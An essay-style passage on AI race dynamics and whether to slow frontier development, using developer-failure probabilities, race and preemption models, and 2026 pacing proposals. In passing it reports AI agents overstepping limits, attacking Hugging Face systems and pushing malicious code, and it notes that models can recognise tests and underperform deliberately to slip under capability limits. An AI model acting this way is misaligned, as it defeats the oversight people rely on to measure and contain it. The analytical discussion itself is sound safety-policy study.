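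He considers unanimous strategies unworkable, though people keep proposing them. Majoritarian strategies sometimes succeed after decades of campaigning, but less often than it seems from history books, because historians seldom write about movements that achieved nothing. Local strategies are usually the most plausible, because raising $100 million, though hard, is far easier than changing world politics.

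A majority of careful developers can keep people safe only if the first powerful AI cannot cause a global catastrophe by itself and the safe AIs can protect people from the few unsafe ones. Yudkowsky compares this to civilisation before nuclear and biological weapons, when most people cooperated and the rest could do harm, but not to the whole world. Under these conditions, governments could make developers publish their safety methods, or punish those whose AI did damage. These measures would not have to prevent every mistake, as long as most developers' AIs were safe.

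If a single uncooperative developer can do global damage, the cooperation of a majority is not enough. In the worst case, one AI could destroy humanity despite the efforts of all the safe ones, and no AI would be powerful enough to stop researchers from building more. Yudkowsky compares this to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs is sure to come up eventually. Developers who deliberately limit their own AI's abilities do not change the outcome unless the limited AIs can defeat the unlimited ones. Only a strategy that every developer followed would work in this worst case, which Yudkowsky thought unlikely.

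Sotala pointed out about biological warfare that how dangerous an ability is depends partly on the defences against it, and people decide how much to spend on those. Better defences could turn a problem that needs everyone's cooperation into one that a majority can handle. Yudkowsky therefore goes too far when he treats the damage one defector could do as a fact of nature that people can't change.

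### The chance that at least one developer fails

Suppose that n developers each have the same probability p of a serious failure, and that their failures are independent. As in Sotos's formula for how long civilisation would last, the chance that all of them avoid failure is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If ten developers each have an independent 5 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. To bring that combined risk down to 5 per cent, each developer would have to cut its own risk to about 0.5 per cent.

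Developers are unlikely to be equally careful. If nine of them have a 1 per cent risk and the tenth has a 20 per cent risk, the chance of at least one failure is about 27 per cent. If the nine careful developers eliminated their own risk, the total would still be 20 per cent. Halving the careless developer's risk instead would lower the total slightly more, to about 18 per cent.

Developers may also fail for the same reasons. In the extreme case, all ten rely on one method that works for all of them or for none, and the chance that at least one fails drops from 40 per cent to 5 per cent, the same as for a single developer. If about half of each developer's risk came from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, the chance would be about 24 per cent.

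If any single failure would be fatal, as in Yudkowsky's condition, shared causes make the world safer, because the chance of at least one failure is 5 per cent rather than 40 per cent. But if the safe developers could contain a few failures, the danger would be many failing at once. The chance that at least five of the ten fail is about one in 16,000 if their risks are independent and 5 per cent if they share one method. With a shared method, all ten would fail together, so nobody would have a safe AI left to help.

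Real developers have much in common. All three organisations with agent incidents in 2026 had the same gap in their monitoring. The leading models are also all neural networks, which learn from data instead of following a programmer's rules. Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that users of neural networks could not tell how the networks reached their decisions. He feared that the field would spend decades perfecting techniques that nobody could make safe, and then have to redo that research.

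It is hard to estimate n. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers, but open-weight models let many more people get something nearly as powerful within months. A careful developer at the frontier therefore gives the world a few months to prepare before less careful people have something similar. Yudkowsky joked about a "Moore's law of mad science", under which the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months.

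The evidence that p varies between developers is better than the evidence for any particular value of p. Only one of the seven developers had a listed human trial of biological uplift in 2025. In AISI's exercises, one company's model overstepped about seven times as often as another's, although a few runs produced most of that difference. A developer that does not test its model is less likely to know whether it is harmless, though it may be.

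### Repeated attempts

Developers also release one model after another. If ten developers each built five models, with an independent 5 per cent risk each time, the chance of at least one failure across the 50 attempts would be 92 per cent. That is too pessimistic if they learn from experience, but they have to learn fast because, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay pointed out, failure can eventually be certain even if the risk keeps shrinking.

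If the risk of failure is 1/2 on the first attempt, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on, the chance of surviving n attempts is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1). Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving 1/(n + 1). The risk on the hundredth attempt is only about 1 per cent, but the chance of getting that far without a failure is also about 1 per cent.

On the faster schedule of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the same kind of cancellation gives a chance of avoiding catastrophe through n attempts of (n + 2) / (2(n + 1)), which is 55 per cent after ten attempts and always more than half. The results differ because the risks on the first schedule add up to an infinite total, whereas those on the faster one add up to about 0.64. The faster schedule requires the risk to fall to about one in 10,000 by the hundredth attempt.

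Yudkowsky makes a similar point about a person who never ages. To have an even chance of living a million years, that person would have to keep their yearly risk of a fatal accident to about 0.7 in a million, which would rule out driving and perhaps crossing the road.

When there are many developers, the risk may not keep falling with each attempt. A newcomer that ignores what others have learned starts over at the first attempt, when the risk is highest. Sharing safety methods helps newcomers start at a lower risk, just as using parts that had already worked in space helped the builders of small satellites.

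### The unilateralist's curse

A developer can do harm without being reckless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which every member wants what is best for everybody and can take some action alone. If each member follows its own judgement, the group will take harmful actions too often, because one member who overestimates the benefits is enough to cause them.

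One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, who released a few European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so, but Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Another is the hydrogen bomb. Four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and all kept it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then worked it out and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

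The decision to publish a model's weights has the same structure. Suppose that four developers have similar models and that publishing any of them would do moderate harm, with a true value of −1. Each developer independently estimates this value with a normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer will wrongly judge publication beneficial about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of the four does so is about half, and with ten developers it is 82 per cent.

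If the four averaged their estimates and acted on the result, the chance of a mistake would be only about 2 per cent. The group has good information, but the most optimistic member decides. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, because everybody else thought the item was worth less.

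Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members share their evidence or defer to the group. If they cannot communicate, each can ask what the action would be worth if every other member had decided against it. They calculate that, when harmful and beneficial actions are equally common and the estimates are fairly noisy, each of four members should act only if the estimated benefit exceeds 1, instead of 0. In the example, this would cut the chance of harmful publication from 50 to about 9 per cent. If publication were beneficial, with a value of +1, the chance that somebody would publish would fall only slightly, from almost 100 to 94 per cent.

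Critics think people apply the unilateralist's curse too widely. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse is not a flaw inherent in all agents. The original paper also found that sufficiently rational agents could avoid it. But companies with investors to satisfy are probably not that rational, and a company cannot easily work out how cautious to be if it doesn't know how many others face the same choice.

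*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who oppose an action should point to specific harms, because a general rule of caution reinforces the natural tendency to defer to others. It gives the example of a religious majority who all take their opinions from one guru. Counting heads would make this look like a broad consensus, although only the guru had formed a judgement. This is a good objection to deferring to a majority whose members have copied each other. It applies equally to an industry in which most companies go ahead because the others are doing so.

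### Why competition makes developers less careful

The unilateralist's curse can arise without rivalry, but rivalry gives developers a reason to be careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

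A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself. All n teams choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is ε × s × e / μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if it wins, ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when gain and cost are equal, which happens at

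s = μ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if this is more than 1.

When the importance of skill relative to cutting corners (μ) and the enmity between teams (e) both equal 1, the chance of disaster in the model is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Halving enmity eliminates the risk with two teams and lowers it to 60 per cent with five. The risk also falls as μ rises, because cutting corners then matters less compared with skill.

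The risk is higher when teams know more. With μ and e still at 1, it rises from 50 to 67 per cent for two teams once each knows its own capability, and from 80 to 83 per cent for five. The risk is the same if everyone's capability is public. A team has more reason to take risks if it knows it is behind, or if it leads but can see a close rival. More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

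These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not estimates for real companies. The model assumes that only the first AI matters and that caution always slows a team down, although customers also pay for reliability. OpenAI twice paused some of its training in 2026 despite competition, so companies do not always cut corners as far as the model predicts. The result about information concerns how capable each team is, not dangers that other teams could learn to avoid, so it does not support keeping accidents secret.

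### Why a shared danger may not stop a race

One might expect developers to stop if the disaster were terrible enough, since it would harm them too. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would make no difference. In Tan's model, two rivals each decide whether to deploy a general AI first. With probability π the AI is safe and has a value of V. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each rival D. Deployment costs the leader I, and the follower receives a share S of the value. The payoffs are

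leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D.

The catastrophe term is the same whether a rival leads or follows, so it cancels out when the rival compares the two. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S) × π), however large D is.

In an invented example, the AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. A safe AI is worth 100 to the leader and nothing to the follower, a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000 for each, and deployment costs the leader 10. The leader can then expect 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and the follower −200. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each prefers leading to following. Tan calls the range of values for a safe AI in which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 12.5, above which leading is better than following, to 262.5, above which deployment is worthwhile in itself. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe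 raises the upper limit to 512.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged.

The incentive is even stronger for a developer that believes itself safer than its rival. If it thinks the rival's AI has only a 70 per cent chance of being safe, it expects to lose 300 by following, so leading is better by 170 instead of 70. Tan calls the extra 100 the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people most worried about AI may have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have all justified their efforts in roughly this way, though at most one of them can be right that their own company is the safest.

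The argument depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. Suppose instead that the rival has some chance q of also holding back, in which case neither side gains or loses anything. Waiting then has an expected value of −200 × (1 − q), which is better than −130 if q is above 35 per cent. If a catastrophe is valued at −2,000, that threshold falls to 17.5 per cent. The size of the danger therefore matters again if one side's restraint might lead the other to hold back too. Tan acknowledges that mutual restraint is stable in a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first, but replies that the model describes the time before a race has begun.

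In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They warn that American efforts to win a race could provoke one, leading both sides to give less attention to safety. If they are right, Tan's assumption does not yet fit the United States and China, though it may better fit companies within one country.

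Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence against this, since each lasted only about two weeks. Tan suggests that governments could change the payoffs by making developers liable for unsafe deployment, or by making the winner share the gains. If the follower received half the value, nobody would gain by going first. No court could collect damages after an existential catastrophe, but Tan argues that liability could still deter a developer beforehand.

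### Whether others could contain one failure

Others may be able to contain one developer's failure before it causes a catastrophe. If ten developers each had a 5 per cent risk of failure, the chance of at least one uncontained failure would fall from 40 per cent to about 5 per cent if others contained nine out of ten failures. There is some evidence that outsiders can help. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did, and the maintainer of a public software project refused the malicious code that an agent in AISI's tests tried to get accepted. But those agents were not trying to do as much damage as possible, and containing them is little evidence that anyone could contain a pathogen that has already begun to spread.

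Rival states could also act against a dangerous project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out that a state would endanger every other state if it lost control of its AI or built one that could dominate them. They expect rivals to respond with sabotage, from cyberattacks that spoil a training run to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that the threat of sabotage already exists and could deter any state from trying to dominate the others through AI.

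If the threat of sabotage works, a state could stop a careless rival without its agreement. But the threat is better suited to deterring deliberate bids for power than to preventing accidents. A company may lose control of a model without realising it, and rivals may not find out in time. OpenAI took nine days to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Sabotage also helps less once an AI has copied itself elsewhere.

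It could also start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead and both may expect to win a war. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states avoid escalation by making clear in advance how they would respond, keeping data centres away from cities and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them.

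### Whether a safe first mover could protect everyone

Yudkowsky's answer in 2008 was a local strategy, in which one group builds a safe AI before anybody builds a dangerous one. It relies on what he called a first-mover effect. The first AI to cross some threshold, such as the ability to improve itself rapidly, would be able to destroy humanity if it were unsafe, or prevent any later AI from doing so if it were safe. Developers would have to succeed only once, but before anybody with lower standards crossed the threshold.

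The lead could be very short. In one of his examples, an AI solves protein folding three days before its rival, invents nanotechnology six hours before it, and uses the nanotechnology to shut the rival down. His precedent is humans, who were only slightly ahead of chimpanzees in evolutionary terms but ended up with all the technology.

He said he could not calculate how likely such a sudden jump was, but he thought it more likely than not. He argued for preparing for one anyway, because the work would still help if AI turned out to improve gradually. Developers could then switch to making the majority of AIs safe.

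In a gentler version of the idea, one safe AI works with human institutions to stop any number of unsafe ones, and people can take back the power they give it. The institutions would need to reliably tell a safe AI from an unsafe one. Nobody can yet do that with confidence, because some models can recognise when they are being tested.

The bridge comparison also leaves out that every group that adopts the plan to be first adds another developer to the race, and the saviour premium gives each one a reason to hurry. A participant in a later discussion, *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, thought there was a strong case that even publicising the dangers of AI had brought powerful AI closer, though it had also helped to build the field of alignment.

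A safe leader may also be unable to protect anybody for long. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any lead short-lived. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to neutralise nuclear weapons. If so, an unsafe first mover would also be less dangerous, and safety would again depend on the majority.

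### The dangers of having fewer developers

Merging ten developers into one would reduce the chance of at least one failure from 40 to 5 per cent, if the merged developer were as careful as each of the ten. It might be more careful, since it would have nobody to race. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams for this reason, along with building trust and agreeing on common aims. Governments might also be able to limit the number of developers without everyone's consent, because advanced AI depends on specialised chips that few places can make. Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking those chips much as states track uranium, though mainly to keep them from terrorists.

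A single developer would have no competitor to expose its mistakes. Anthropic found its 2026 incidents only because another company had reported one. If the single developer's method had a hidden flaw, nobody else would have tried a different method, and no independent AI would be available to help.

It could also misuse its position. An AI powerful enough to shut down every other project would have what Carlsmith calls a unilateral advantage, and whoever controlled it might have one too. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and warn that AI surveillance could keep a totalitarian government in power indefinitely. Permanent rule of that kind would be an existential catastrophe even if the AI did exactly what its owners wanted.

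Several governments could run a joint project so that none controlled it alone. But if every member had to approve each decision, any one of them could block a necessary safety measure. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and give the vetoes of the UN Security Council's five permanent members as an example. Majority voting would avoid the problem, as long as outvoted members did not leave and start their own projects.

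## The case for slowing down, and the case against

People who accept the argument for caution can still disagree about how cautious to be. A developer that has built a powerful AI can launch it now, hold it back while researchers make it safer, or never launch it. Governments face the same choice for a whole industry. The best choice depends on how likely and how bad a disaster would be, how quickly further work would reduce the risk, and what people would lose by waiting.

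### When waiting is worth its cost

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a similar choice, whether to develop wild land before anyone knows how valuable it would be if left alone. Claude Henry published a closely related analysis the same year. If nobody can undo the development and people will know more later, leaving the land alone has extra value because it keeps both choices open. A planner who looks only at average costs and benefits will overlook this value and may build too soon. The argument applies even to a planner who does not mind taking risks.

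Suppose that a successful AI launch is worth 100, that a disaster costs 100, and that the risk of disaster today is 10 per cent. Launching now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. Suppose also that a year's delay takes 3 per cent off the value of the whole gamble. If the risk falls to p in that year, waiting is better when

0.97 × (100 − 200 × p) > 80,

which means that p has to be below about 8.8 per cent. A year of safety research would have to remove about an eighth of the risk.

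A disaster may do much more harm than success does good. If the harm is 500, launching now is worth only 40, and waiting is better as long as the risk falls below about 9.8 per cent. If the harm is 1,000, launching now is worse than never launching, and the developer should wait until the risk is below about 9.1 per cent. If the harm is 10,000, the developer should wait until the risk is below about 1 per cent, however many years that takes.

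In these examples waiting is worthwhile because the AI becomes safer, but it can also be worthwhile if researchers only learn more about the AI. Suppose the 10 per cent means that one such system in ten has a fatal flaw that nobody can repair, but that a year of testing would reveal. The developer would then launch only the sound systems, and waiting would be worth 0.97 × 90, or about 87, which is more than 80. A test that never rejected a sound system would need to catch only about a quarter of the flawed ones to justify the year. But if the developer would launch whatever the result, the test has no value and waiting is worse than launching immediately.

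Waiting keeps options open only if nobody else removes them, and a rival may do so by launching a less safe AI in the meantime. Delay can also do irreversible harm, because people who die of cancer during the wait can't benefit from a later cure.

This reasoning differs from a precautionary principle that forbids any risky act. Such a principle would bar a developer from launching an AI with a 0.01 per cent risk of disaster, however many lives it would save. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that strong versions forbid everything, since doing nothing is risky too. Governments adopted a weaker version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. People can accept this version and still weigh the downsides of delay.

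### How likely experts think a disaster is

The 10 per cent in the example is invented, and real estimates vary widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5 per cent. When the question mentioned people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10 per cent.

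The Forecasting Research Institute questioned a smaller group in more depth in 2022. Over several months, superforecasters and subject experts made predictions and tried to persuade each other. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert at 3 per cent. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were about 2 and 12 per cent. Debate barely narrowed the gap between the groups, but both thought such a catastrophe was several times as likely as extinction.

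None of these numbers is very reliable. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers that Grace and colleagues contacted replied, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. Wording also mattered a great deal. Respondents expected machines to outperform people at every *task* by 2047 but did not expect them to be able to automate every *occupation* until 2116, although the two questions are nearly the same. The forecasters in the tournament had good records on questions that resolve within a year or two, but such records are a poor guide to how well someone can predict a unique event decades away. They also underestimated AI. The median superforecaster expected it to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030, but it reached that standard in 2025.

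A forecast also depends on the precautions the forecaster expects people to take. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent may think AI is harmless, or may think it is dangerous but expect governments to step in. Using that 1 per cent to argue that governments need not step in would be circular.

The risk estimates differ enough to change the decision on whether to delay. In the example with equal gains and losses, a risk of 0.38 per cent makes launching now worth more than 99, so a year's delay would not be worthwhile even if it removed all the risk. It would become worthwhile only if a disaster were about seven times as bad as success is good. With a 5 per cent risk, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk below about 3.6 per cent. With MIRI's figure of 90 per cent, no sensible developer would launch.

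### What a year of delay costs

Bostrom, the philosopher who did much to make superintelligence a public worry, makes the fullest recent case against a long delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and argues that critics who compare AI development to Russian roulette forget that everyone alive is already going to die. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that served people well might cure most diseases and reverse ageing.

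Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. A launch with a probability x of killing everyone at once then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The result depends on the size of the medical gain. If a superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

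These limits compare launching now with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that the risk falls over time, the best delay is usually a few years at most. It is short if safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. The best delay is longest when research progresses at an intermediate rate.

He also thinks the timing of a pause matters. Before a powerful AI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the real system, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research, so the risk should fall fastest in the first weeks and months. In many of his scenarios, it is therefore best to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before general use. Where tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, developers should base the length of the pause on the results,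 launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing.

This is a serious argument, but Bostrom's model overstates the number of lives lost to a short delay. In it, everyone has the same one-in-40 chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year. The real number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day, because most of the world's people are young and will die decades from now. A year's delay would therefore lead to less than a third as many deaths as the model implies, and somewhat longer pauses would be worthwhile.

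Whose interests count makes a bigger difference. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people alive today. He warned readers of the online version that it omits factors that matter to the best timing overall, and in the discussion there he declined to defend this perspective as the correct one. If future generations count, extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone alive today, while a ten-year delay would be almost no loss to those generations. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, on that view, even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for rushing "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

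The economist Charles Jones studied a related trade-off in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his basic model, AI makes people richer at a rate g each year but carries a yearly risk δ of killing everyone. Society should keep using it until

v = g / δ,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of spending. A further year of growth is then no longer worth a further year of risk. Jones takes v to be about 6 today. If AI adds 10 per cent to incomes each year at a 1 per cent risk, society should stop when v reaches 10.

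How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Under one standard assumption, v takes 40 years to reach 10. By then people would be 55 times as rich, but society would have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra money loses its value faster, v reaches 10 in about four and a half years, and the total risk is only about 4 per cent. Economists consider both assumptions reasonable. If AI also lengthens lives, society should tolerate much more risk, because people would be risking lives to save lives as well as to get richer.

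*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) offers a simpler rule. Society should wait as long as the chance of a safe launch grows by a larger percentage each year than the background risk, which is the yearly risk of death or extinction from other causes. If the chance of a safe launch is 90 per cent and the background risk is Bostrom's one in 40, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of disaster by at least 2.25 percentage points. At the real death rate, 0.7 points is enough. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival, and puts the yearly risk of extinction from other causes at 0.1 per cent, would wait for an improvement of 0.09 points. People who agree completely about AI can therefore differ by a factor of 25 in how much improvement they would require to justify another year's delay.

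Binder warns safety researchers that a technique that makes AI somewhat safer may not lower the total risk. Selfish developers who value their own survival would accept larger gambles than society should, so they could respond to the technique by launching sooner.

### Proposals to slow down in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed regulating frontier AI much as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with required technical tests. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They requested tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex,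 *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026).

In terms of Arrow and Fisher's argument, the signatories wanted to create an option to slow down later. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that companies and governments have to prepare in advance, because they will not be able to agree on a good mechanism during an emergency. OpenAI endorsed the statement and said AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it.

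By September, Amodei wanted companies to slow down immediately, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI was improving too fast for work on its risks to keep up. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed the call, but policymakers' reactions were mixed. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These commitments should make risks easier to see, but they do not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

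In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would let the authorities control the pace of development. It would also limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models, which then do the same. A new model much more capable than its predecessors could not help to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days. METR found that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

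Anthropic set itself a wait of only 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if six more generations of Claude would lead to an AI beyond human control, this policy would give humanity 84 more days. He compares developers to someone driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who should stop rather than slow down a little.

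His arithmetic is right, but a waiting period matters more as development speeds up. If each model helps to build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days allows four to six. Even the longer wait might change little at today's pace, but it would change a great deal if AI could otherwise design its successor in a week. The previous model can keep doing research during the wait, though, so progress would slow without stopping.

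Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that the delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. This is some evidence that developers can use extra time well, though the number of fixes doesn't measure how much the risk fell.

OpenAI's proposal would limit how capable AI becomes more than how fast it develops. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say they want to keep building more capable AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. These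 limits would be only as reliable as the tests used to measure capability, and a model above the limit could appear to be below it by deliberately doing badly on the tests.

Others want a complete stop. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, called for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. A moratorium on data centres would be a cruder measure, because it would slow the growth of computing power for every purpose, including medical research and cyber defence. Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* in July that the push for one was going mainstream among Democrats in the US House of Representatives.

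### Rivals that do not slow down

Amodei considers a pause or a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Competition also limits what a single company can do. He wrote that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company with a three-month lead loses about half of it by waiting six weeks.

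In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by an AI company, Decker (2026) argues that losing a lead could make the world less safe. Careful monitoring and delays cost money, and a company can afford them only if it is ahead and has some market power. If today's leaders paused, others would catch up, and all of them would then take greater risks to get ahead. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he thinks a pause now would be too early.

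The writer Scott Alexander made a related argument in the post *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the view that safety-minded people at AI companies should stop work at once, whatever their competitors do, and warn the public. As Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander would still like a global pause. If that fails, he wants to keep a fallback available, in which the more careful companies race ahead, use their lead to make their AI safe, and release it just before less careful ones catch up.

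Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that this amounts to the same policy as a nationalist race, since each side believes it is the good one and must get there first. The criticism is fair, because every developer can tell itself the same story, as the discussion of the "saviour premium" showed. A lead also protects nobody unless the company eventually uses it to slow down, rather than always finding a reason to keep it for later.

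A pause can be conditional, however. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes one in which a company stops its research into new capabilities, moves the staff to safety and product work, and resumes if its rivals do not follow. This limits the loss if nobody follows, and gives rivals a chance to show whether they would stop, which nobody can learn from speeches. Irving concedes that the company would have to judge ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour, and companies seldom act on evidence of that kind.

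International agreement would reduce these problems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides would both gain from restraint but each does better by defecting. The usual remedies are verification and penalties, which are both still at an early stage for AI. The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Although a hotline can keep a misunderstanding from growing, neither country can use it to verify whether the other is secretly training a larger model.

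A pause can also lead to a sudden jump in ability once it ends. If companies stopped training but kept buying chips, they could then train a far larger model in one step. People would have less experience with systems of intermediate ability and would lose much of the benefit of gradual progress. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

### Concentrated power and regulatory capture

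Any slowdown would need enforcement, which could concentrate power. A worldwide halt would require an authority able to inspect every large data centre and punish anyone who refused to comply, and whoever ran it would have unusual power. A plan that lets a few trusted companies continue in private would give those companies AI that nobody else had. Buterin points out that people who expect AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution naturally want everyone to share it, rather than have a small group in one country decide who gets access.

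Critics also suspect the companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules in its own favour, often to keep out competitors. Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic had been accused of this because it supported regulation. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, applied the term "regulatory capture" to the November plan as well.

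The charge that safety rules favor large developers is fair for some measures but not others. Audits and resident evaluators cost roughly the same whatever a company's income, so they burden small developers more. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in revenue, but half at one with $40 million. Exempting small models would remove most of this problem. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier has the opposite effect, because it delays the leaders while everyone else catches up.

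According to Lotz, Amodei also wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, whereas an industry that wanted weak rules would prefer a single national limit. But Anthropic does have reasons to hurry. It went public in November, and The Straits Times attributes the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the proposed 60 to 90 partly to investor pressure. A company's self-interest is a reason to examine its proposals closely, but it does not show that they are bad.

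### Doubts about power-seeking AI

The case for slowing down is weaker if misaligned AI is unlikely to seek power. Many arguments for the danger begin with instrumental convergence, the idea that power, money and survival help with almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that much follows from it. Money would help with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

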